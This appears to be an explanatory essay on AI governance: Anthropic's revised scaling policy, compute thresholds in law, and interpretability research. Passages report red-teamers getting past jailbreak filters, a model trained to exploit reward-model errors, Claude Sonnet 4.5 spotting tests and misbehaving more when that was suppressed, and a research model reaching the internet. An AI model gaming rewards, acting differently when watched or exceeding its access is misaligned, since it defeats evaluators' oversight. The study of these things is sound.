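If L is 10 and declaring means installing a filter that costs 2, the company will declare once it thinks the chance is above 20 percent. If declaring means a long pause that costs 9, it will wait until it thinks the chance is above 90 percent. The more drastic the required response, the more certain the company will want to be before declaring, so it would give the most serious warnings last.

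Anthropic brought D close to zero, which removes the reason to stay silent but also means that declaring a threshold crossed no longer stops anything. Aysja read Karnofsky's account and drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if staff feel pressure to understate a danger because admitting it would have serious consequences for the company, that is a reason to doubt the company can govern itself rather than a reason to remove those consequences.

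Another remedy would be to have outsiders make the judgement. Anthropic has partly adopted this, requiring outside review of a Risk Report only for very capable models. Karnofsky would like more outside review and says the company is already running trials. He thinks suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees are friends with people at the non-profits that could do the work, and may later donate to those organisations.

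It also proved much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping with biological weapons. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks that if Anthropic had paused during it, outsiders would have believed the company was raising a false alarm.

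### What the policy achieved inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of success is the defence against *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A good defence requires cooperation from engineers, sales staff and outside partners, most of whom have other priorities. He believes Anthropic built a stronger defence than it would have without something like the RSP, because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal.

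Habryka guessed that someone could still get past any model's defences in roughly ten hours, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic's Drake Thomas replied that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the safeguards in question didn't cover. A researcher involved in that test agreed, adding that the team had later got past the biological filters too, but that it took about 40 hours and Anthropic then fixed the flaw. This suggests that the filters were a real obstacle, though not a large one for a determined group.

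Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, but it also concentrated their efforts on protecting model weights. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. This may be a small-scale case of displacement, in which a public promise about one danger drew effort away from others.

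He concludes that ambitious goals work when people can reach them. The ASL-3 filters were difficult but possible. The later security goals were so unrealistic that staff could either bet on approaches unlikely to work or carry on as usual and hope the deadline never came. He writes that unachievable or misdirected goals can become "forces for harm".

This puts the pause commitment at grade 3 on the reversal scale. One of its main proponents concedes that it distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk, and the company rebuilt the policy partly for that reason. The grade applies only to the commitment, not to RSPs in general, which Anthropic and other companies still use. The grade also doesn't vindicate Campos, who had warned that RSPs would reassure people while demanding too little, since Karnofsky gave up the pause because he thought it demanded too much.

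Habryka's prediction about security did come true. He had told Anthropic employees for years that they could not protect their models from the most capable governments and would have to change the security requirement before it applied. He says they dismissed his warning and told him to defer to the company's security chief.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The change angered many people who had taken the pause seriously. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He said they presented it as the firm commitment he could hold them to, unlike the vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier.

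His main evidence was Hubinger's reply to Akash. Hubinger responded that he had only described where the policy's lines were, and had never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. This reading of the exchange is strained, because Akash had asked when Anthropic would "actually pause", and a line that the company can move upon reaching it doesn't answer that question. The prediction market on a pause had fallen to about zero by April 2026.

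Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Thomas, who supports the new version, as saying that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. Thomas thought this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. He also wishes people would judge revisions on their merits rather than assume that any loosening is dishonourable.

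Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise whatever the consequences. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but that the company should still be held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to. He objected most to the company still using the word "committed" for things it can revise, and suggested "intending" instead.

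GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund started out fairly negative about the change and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, since the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

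Critics also saw a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. If no company can safely stop alone, they argued, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for laws that would make every company stop, and its efforts seemed to fall short of that. Later in 2026, Amodei called for a legislated slowdown, which partly addresses this criticism.

### Whether the policies delayed regulation

The most serious charge against RSPs is that they displaced laws, or the people who might have won those laws. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to promote voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Karnofsky himself notes that hopes for strict laws were close to their peak when the first RSP came out, which is when a substitute would have done the most damage.

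*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) had predicted the opposite, that RSPs would make regulation easier because governments would have existing practices to learn from and a clear way to improve on them step by step.

The evidence since then favours the prediction, at least for modest laws. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks and three laws that drew on them: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three laws lead developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and use computing power to determine which developers are covered. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require something companies already do.

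Company policies could have influenced the later code of practice that fills in the AI Act's details, but not the decision to regulate, because the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the first RSP.

The template has also carried over into law less than its creators hoped. Karnofsky says that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. One reader disputed this because the EU's code allows a company to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the company makes that judgement using its own framework. If a law mainly requires companies to follow their own policies, they can weaken its effect by weakening those policies. Anthropic now uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so version 3.0 of its policy did not automatically lower those duties.

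RSPs could have done net harm by making a strict law less likely. Suppose they did 3 units of good directly and raised the chance of a modest law worth 4 units by 50 percentage points, for a total benefit of 5 units. If a strict law would have been worth 20 units, RSPs did net harm only if they lowered its chance by more than 25 percentage points.

No one has shown an effect that large. Neither Habryka nor Ó hÉigeartaigh named a legislator who had backed away from a strict law because company policies seemed good enough. President Biden issued his executive order a month after Anthropic's first RSP, so the policy did not stop him from acting. Anthropic attributes the later loss of interest to a political shift toward growth and competitiveness, which could have happened without any RSPs. Still, someone who values a strict law at 200 units would need a drop of only 2.5 points, which is too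 small to detect.

Habryka argues that around 2023 the safety movement had to choose between asking governments directly to slow AI down and asking for conditional commitments, and that it put most of its resources into the second. Researchers joined METR and similar organisations to build the tests that would trigger a pause. In his view, this effort failed completely, because there are now no reliable triggers for a pause and no commitments to pause. He would have preferred that people openly warn politicians about extinction and work for measures such as legal liability or limits on building data centres.

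One of Habryka's earlier opponents replied that Habryka's perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine", and planned to write about why. This person still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's argument, so the concession applies more to his old predictions about RSPs than to his new account of what RSPs displaced.

Habryka guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone to plans of this kind, but others disputed his figures. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical safety. Another commenter listed 14 people at METR with years of involvement in the field, and Barnes answered that most of them had not been working full-time on technical safety before METR hired them. Habryka cared less about this distinction, because he thinks people who can explain the danger to politicians are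 scarcer than technical researchers. He had also said that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around the RSP, but he later withdrew that estimate and put the share at 15 to 20 percent.

Karnofsky rejected the comparison because he had seen almost no political interest in slowing AI down immediately, and so doubted that the people working on tests could have won such a law. Habryka pointed to SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, as the closest anyone had come to direct regulation. The bill shows there was some political interest, but its failure suggests that such a law would have been hard to win.

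Thomas's further defence was that companies should try out a policy voluntarily before governments make it law. Precise thresholds set years in advance turned out to work badly, and if legislators had copied them in 2023, everyone might now be stuck with them. This is a good argument for experiments in general, but it is less reassuring if strict laws were most likely to pass during the years spent on this one.

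### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to an Axios article on the company's plans to rewrite its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused more of its work the following month, suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

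Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of an RSP. The September pause is consistent with that view, because it lasted 11 days, whereas he was thinking of months or years, and it followed an incident rather than a test result that crossed a published threshold.

OpenAI's pause does show that a company can stop its most valuable work at short notice without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because there was no dispute that the model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could quickly put a remedy in place by running its most advanced training without live internet access. Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause when the evidence was ambiguous and the remedy might have taken years.

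## Compute thresholds: a simple trigger and its side effects

A law that makes AI developers publish safety plans or report accidents has to define which developers it covers. Since 2023 legislators have usually done this with *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most critics think this number is a poor guide to danger, which would make the laws useless, but a few think the laws could also do harm.

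### Why regulators count operations

Legislators would rather regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. Training compute is much easier to measure, and Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is currently the best way to find the models that deserve a closer look. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute in advance and have security ready when training starts.

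Outsiders can check the number too. An Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so a developer would need a thousand of them for about a year to reach 10²⁵. A cloud provider would notice a customer that large without seeing the model or its data.

Training compute also correlates with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming low rental prices. Most university groups and small start-ups can't spend that much on one model, so the rules don't burden them.

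The connection with danger is looser. Generally, more compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction makes it more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. Each step has exceptions, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would have to test their models and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. American environmental regulators similarly use a pollutant's concentration to decide whether a site needs a full risk assessment.

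### Two worked examples

A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to improve the prediction.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

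6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters in total but only about 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

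6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, on most standard tests.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and put DeepSeek-V3 well above the threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate, because inactive parameters require almost no arithmetic. But a company and a regulator could easily disagree about such a model if the law didn't say which parameters to count.

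### The laws in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 |
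| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and a cost of $100 million | Put safeguards against catastrophe in place | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025, amended 2026 | 10²⁶, with the same revenue test | Similar to SB 53, plus registration with the state | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

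The executive order had little time to work. Heim and Koessler wrote that no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations by July 2024. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The European threshold has more force. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many people use it.

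New York's law changed considerably before it took effect. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes an earlier version that covered models above 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops both the cost test and the distillation clause. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total number of operations.

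New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it. A week later, the attorney general set up a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

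### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that none of the policies explained why it used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. She also thought researchers were bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could say whether a given number was right.

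Her main evidence is that small models have improved quickly. On one public leaderboard, the typical top score for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 39 percent to 77 percent in about two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

The laws count compute, however, not parameters, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developers train it for long enough. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Hooker's point still holds, because Llama was the better model and needed only about a fifth of the compute, but the gap is smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

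Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat larger ones. If new dangers first appear in the most advanced models, a threshold will catch them when they are new but be much less useful a year or two later. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about two years later, and no American threshold would apply.

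Hooker also worried that there were no clear rules for counting compute. For instance, developers might combine several models that each fall below the threshold into a system that would exceed it. And two models can have the same count even if only one has had safety training.

These are all arguments that thresholds don't work. Hooker comes closest to alleging harm when she notes that governments have few people with AI expertise and should be open about where they use them. *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's guide for policymakers based on her paper, goes further and warns that thresholds could divert safety staff from "near-term, real-world risks". That would be displacement, but the warning describes a possibility rather than an actual case, and Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI.

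New York has reduced this risk for its own budget by making large developers pay for the office that administers the law. But the office still has to hire from the same small pool of experts, and its workload could grow quickly under a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

### Ord on compute spent after training

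A developer can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when people use it. Reasoning models use a lot of this *inference compute*. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that inference compute could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used a rough formula in which each tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a 10⁰·⁷-fold increase, or roughly fivefold, in training compute. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Its effective exponent is

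24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ operations but fall below every general threshold in the table. Ord acknowledged that many techniques then in use stopped improving at some point, however much inference compute was added, so a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much inference compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought OpenAI's deep research tool might well outperform a system trained with 10²⁶ operations in the ordinary way.

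In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They recommended leaving that extra compute out of the total because it was usually about 1 percent. New York's legislators made a better choice by counting reinforcement learning, which became far more important once companies started building reasoning models. The preamble to the European law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. None of these totals includes the compute that customers use later.

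Ord also argues that compute thresholds can be useless, but his analysis gives a reason to worry less about the models that escape them. A model that needs enormous inference compute to be dangerous is expensive to run, so a criminal who downloads it can't do much with it without a great many chips. Among the models that escape, distilled ones are the cheapest to run, because their developers spend the compute for the extra ability during training and users don't have to.

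### Newsom's "false sense of security"

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that by covering only the largest models the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting.

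Newsom was alleging that the threshold could cause harm, which would require someone to take fewer precautions because of it. For example, a drug company might skip its own tests of a small biology model because the state had not listed it as dangerous. Newsom gave no such case, and nobody can look for one under SB 1047 because it never became law.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so he evidently found the threshold itself acceptable. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safeguards in place, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Heim and Koessler had recommended pairing a compute threshold with light duties like these, because an inaccurate measure then does less damage.

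Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* objects to the alternative of regulating uses because, if a developer builds a dangerous system, nobody can enforce restrictions on every user. This is a good reason to have some rules for developers, but it doesn't show that training compute is the right way to decide which developers the rules cover.

The veto message also contains evidence against the idea that thresholds crowd out other rules. Newsom mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so California's legislators had evidently passed those bills as well as the threshold bill.

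There is more reason for concern in Europe. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, that cover models of any size. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties that depend on the threshold are already enforceable, so people who assume the whole Act is in force may trust some small systems more than they should. That misplaced trust would result from the delay, and there is no sign that the threshold caused the delay.

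### Training just below the line

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds could cause a different harm. Developers already try to use less compute because it is expensive, and thresholds give them "yet another incentive" to do so. If they respond by inventing more efficient methods and publishing them, everyone can build more capable models for the same money. The threshold would then advance AI capabilities as a side effect and undermine itself.

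Compute thresholds probably add little to large companies' incentive to use less compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company that halves the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP model saves about $35 million, so it would look for efficient methods with or without a law. Filling in New York's forms should cost far less than that. A small company has more reason to avoid the paperwork, but New York's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

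A developer could also stop training early. Heim and Koessler reply that this makes the model less capable and so less risky. But a developer close to the threshold may sacrifice little. They report that the compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so a company that cuts a planned run from 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to just under 10²⁵ falls only about three and a half months behind that trend. A company planning to use 10²⁷ operations would have to give up 99 percent of its compute to get under the threshold.

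Distillation is a more attractive way around the threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that is nearly as good but takes fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Fenwick adds that this may not work in Europe, where the Commission can use other evidence of a model's abilities. Distillation is more likely to work in New York now that the clause on distilled models is gone.

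No published data appear to show that any developer has changed a training run because of a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is not good evidence that one did, since DeepSeek had other strong reasons to save compute, including American limits on chip exports to China. Researchers could look for a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP and a gap just above it, using the method economists use to study how people respond to tax brackets. They would need more accurate compute figures than most companies publish.

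### Political backlash

Critics of President Biden's executive order say it turned Republicans against AI safety. The compute threshold was probably a minor part of this. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, but didn't mention the threshold. Trump's revocation of the order doesn't count toward grade 3 on the reversal scale because he wasn't one of the order's proponents.

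The threshold has survived the backlash. California and New York both adopted 10²⁶ after the revocation, and Illinois has passed its own law on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank in Washington, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". This support suggests that thresholds have not made this kind of regulation unacceptable to the right.

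SB 1047 is harder to judge. After the veto, one of its sponsors said in a statement published by the California State Senate that the bill had "inspired a national movement". Sponsors often make such claims after a defeat, but California did pass a milder law the following year. The fight over the bill may also have hardened the industry's opposition to state AI laws, and some politicians now want federal law to override them. They mainly object that companies would face different rules in every state, a problem that replacing the threshold with another trigger wouldn't solve.

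Compute thresholds are therefore at grade 1. Newsom and Hyperdimensional have made serious arguments that thresholds could backfire, but supporters have conceded only that they are inaccurate and will need changing.

### Moving the line and adding other tests

Supporters usually answer that governments can update a threshold. The European Commission can do so without a new law, and New York's office will recommend changes in annual reports from 2028. However, it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better methods let developers build the same dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips also bring more small companies above it over time, which is a reason to raise it.

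Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it is hard to reconcile with her own warning about small models. Suppose the rule covers the top 10 percent, and this year's top models can help someone make a biological weapon. If half of all models can do so next year, most of those models will be exempt. A percentage threshold suits a government that wants early warning of new abilities, but a government worried about a particular ability needs a threshold that falls over time or a direct test for that ability.

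Hooker also suggested replacing compute with an index of several measures. Ord considered a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from extra inference compute, but noted that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear. Heim and Koessler would add tests of ability, or the number of users, but only after compute has served as the first filter, because nobody knows those things before training begins. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers are converging on a similar position, that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

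After OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The threshold was meant to catch companies like OpenAI, so a better trigger would not have helped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August and was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November.

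## Interpretability: the reputation as the safest bet

Interpretability researchers want to find out what a model will do by looking inside it. For years few people in AI safety objected to this work, because understanding a powerful machine seemed better than not understanding it on almost any view of the future. Critics have since argued that the research has delivered little and that it could do harm, though there is far more evidence for the first criticism.

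### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Many of these numbers are the outputs of *neurons*, the network's basic units. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and some do. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that early image models had neurons for wheels and for cars, and the car neuron responded to a car with wheels underneath. But when Anthropic studied language models in 2021, most neurons seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of things.

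The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across several neurons. A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this could work.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| Anger | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so nobody could work out its meaning by watching it alone. But the patterns across both neurons are easy to tell apart. You get a concept's score by multiplying each reading by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. If a sentence about bridges produces readings of 2 and 0, bridges scores 2, while anger and chemistry each score −1. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only bridges, at the correct strength.

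The method becomes less accurate as more concepts appear together. A sentence about bridges and anger, each at strength 2, gives readings of 1 and 1.73. Both concepts then score 1, half their true strength. If all three concepts are equally strong, the readings cancel to zero and none of the concepts can be detected. A model can therefore represent extra concepts only if few of them are active at once.

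In a real model, nobody knows the rows of the table. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to learn them. It translates the activations into the strengths of a very large number of candidate concepts, known as *features*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

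The second term pushes the autoencoder to explain each word with few features. A larger λ gives simpler explanations but a less accurate copy.

Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made a version of Claude that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3 percent. Researchers also trace *circuits*, the connections by which one feature activates another. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

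### Why it seemed safe to support

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why this research would reduce the risk of extinction. Among them were that it could check models for deception before release, give regulators something to inspect, and find real examples of dangerous behaviour that would convince sceptics. Another was that the research might not need a detailed justification, because it is hard to imagine a world where "actually understanding how our black box systems work" would not help.

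The list of 19 ways interpretability could help was reassuring, but Nanda noted that many of them overlapped. Most require researchers to read a model's internals reliably. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of working, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one would work, but that falls to 5 percent if they all depend on the same breakthrough.

By 2025 the research had support from rival companies and from universities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profits. (*Mechanistic* interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a network from its smallest parts upward.)

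Amodei made the boldest case for interpretability that year. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which he thought would probably reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" that researchers could build one within five to ten years. Since he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, he asked companies, universities and governments to speed up interpretability research, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He also recommended transparency laws and limits on chip exports to China, and described these and the faster research as good ideas with "few meaningful downsides".

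### Charbel-Raphaël's critique and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability and steered students into it, wrote one of the most thorough attacks, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. His main objection was that other methods would work better for almost everything people hoped to do with interpretability. For example, he expected that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would have played a large part in the discovery.

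He also argued that finding a suspicious feature in a model is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A feature for guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns in photographs. Likewise, a model needs some concept of lying to follow the plot of a crime novel, even if it never lies.

Finding no suspicious feature would not prove much either. Charbel-Raphaël borrowed an example from Evan Hubinger about a factory cleaning robot, which has no stored plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so that an inspector could find, even by reading its every thought, and may still seize power when the chance comes.

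Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that a full explanation of a model could be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than three years to finish. Greenblatt thought that this kind of research had to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful, and that it was very far from achieving them.

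Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected to judging basic science by its planned uses. He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have given a practical reason for studying astronomy. Ngo thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of neural networks, which was reason enough to recommend it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it.

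Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave a more practical reply, saying he hoped interpretability would give other safety methods new tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each could criticise what the other was privately "thinking about" as well as what it said. After a dangerous incident, investigators could find out whether the model had been deceptive or merely mistaken. Another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, thought much of the critique amounted to saying existing work was unimpressive, which is a reason to do better work.

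Ngo's comparison with astronomy justifies having some people study neural networks without a plan. It doesn't establish how many, and astronomers had no deadline. Charbel-Raphaël accepted that some researchers should do this work, so the two sides' disagreement about its usefulness was mainly over how many people should do it.

Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post and graded its claims for accuracy. He had been surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, and no longer thought that detecting deception was out of reach. But he noted that one of the best autoencoders reproduced only about 65 percent of the variation in a model's activations, so a model rebuilt from its features would perform very poorly. He still could not name a practical task on a realistic model that mechanistic methods did better than ordinary ones.

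### Google DeepMind's negative results

Nanda had moved to Google DeepMind, where in March 2025 his team reported a direct test of whether sparse autoencoders do a practical job better than simpler tools. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, and the team compared autoencoder features with a *probe*, a much simpler detector. To build a probe, researchers take activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups, without needing to know what any individual neuron means.

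The simple probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of messages absent from their training examples. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team decided to put less effort into improving sparse autoencoders.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's direction. Over the previous year, the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that stand between today's AI and a good outcome, with experiments to measure whether its methods help. It still studied models' internals, including with probes.

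This result was a serious disappointment for anyone who had expected autoencoders to become the main safety tool. In the formula for net effect, N = B − C − pA, it lowers B, the harm prevented, but does not raise C, the harm caused. Someone who had used an autoencoder where a probe would have caught more harmful messages would be worse off, but the team published its results before companies depended on the method.

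### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic published more encouraging ones. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models used in RLHF by exploiting their errors. The model learned 52 behaviours of this kind, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. According to Anthropic, these researchers then gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain what caused it.

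Three of the four teams discovered the hidden goal. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which helped them notice that the model was representing ideas about reward models' errors.

The result contradicts the claim that interpretability is useless for auditing, but it can't show how much interpretability added. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the errors, and a team could have found those documents with an ordinary text search. A better test would give every team the training data but only some teams access to the model's internals.

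Stronger evidence comes from a commercial model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that influenced him. The model did extremely well on tests for misbehaviour, but it often recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often. The researchers could not have learned from reading its answers how it would behave if it believed the situation was real.

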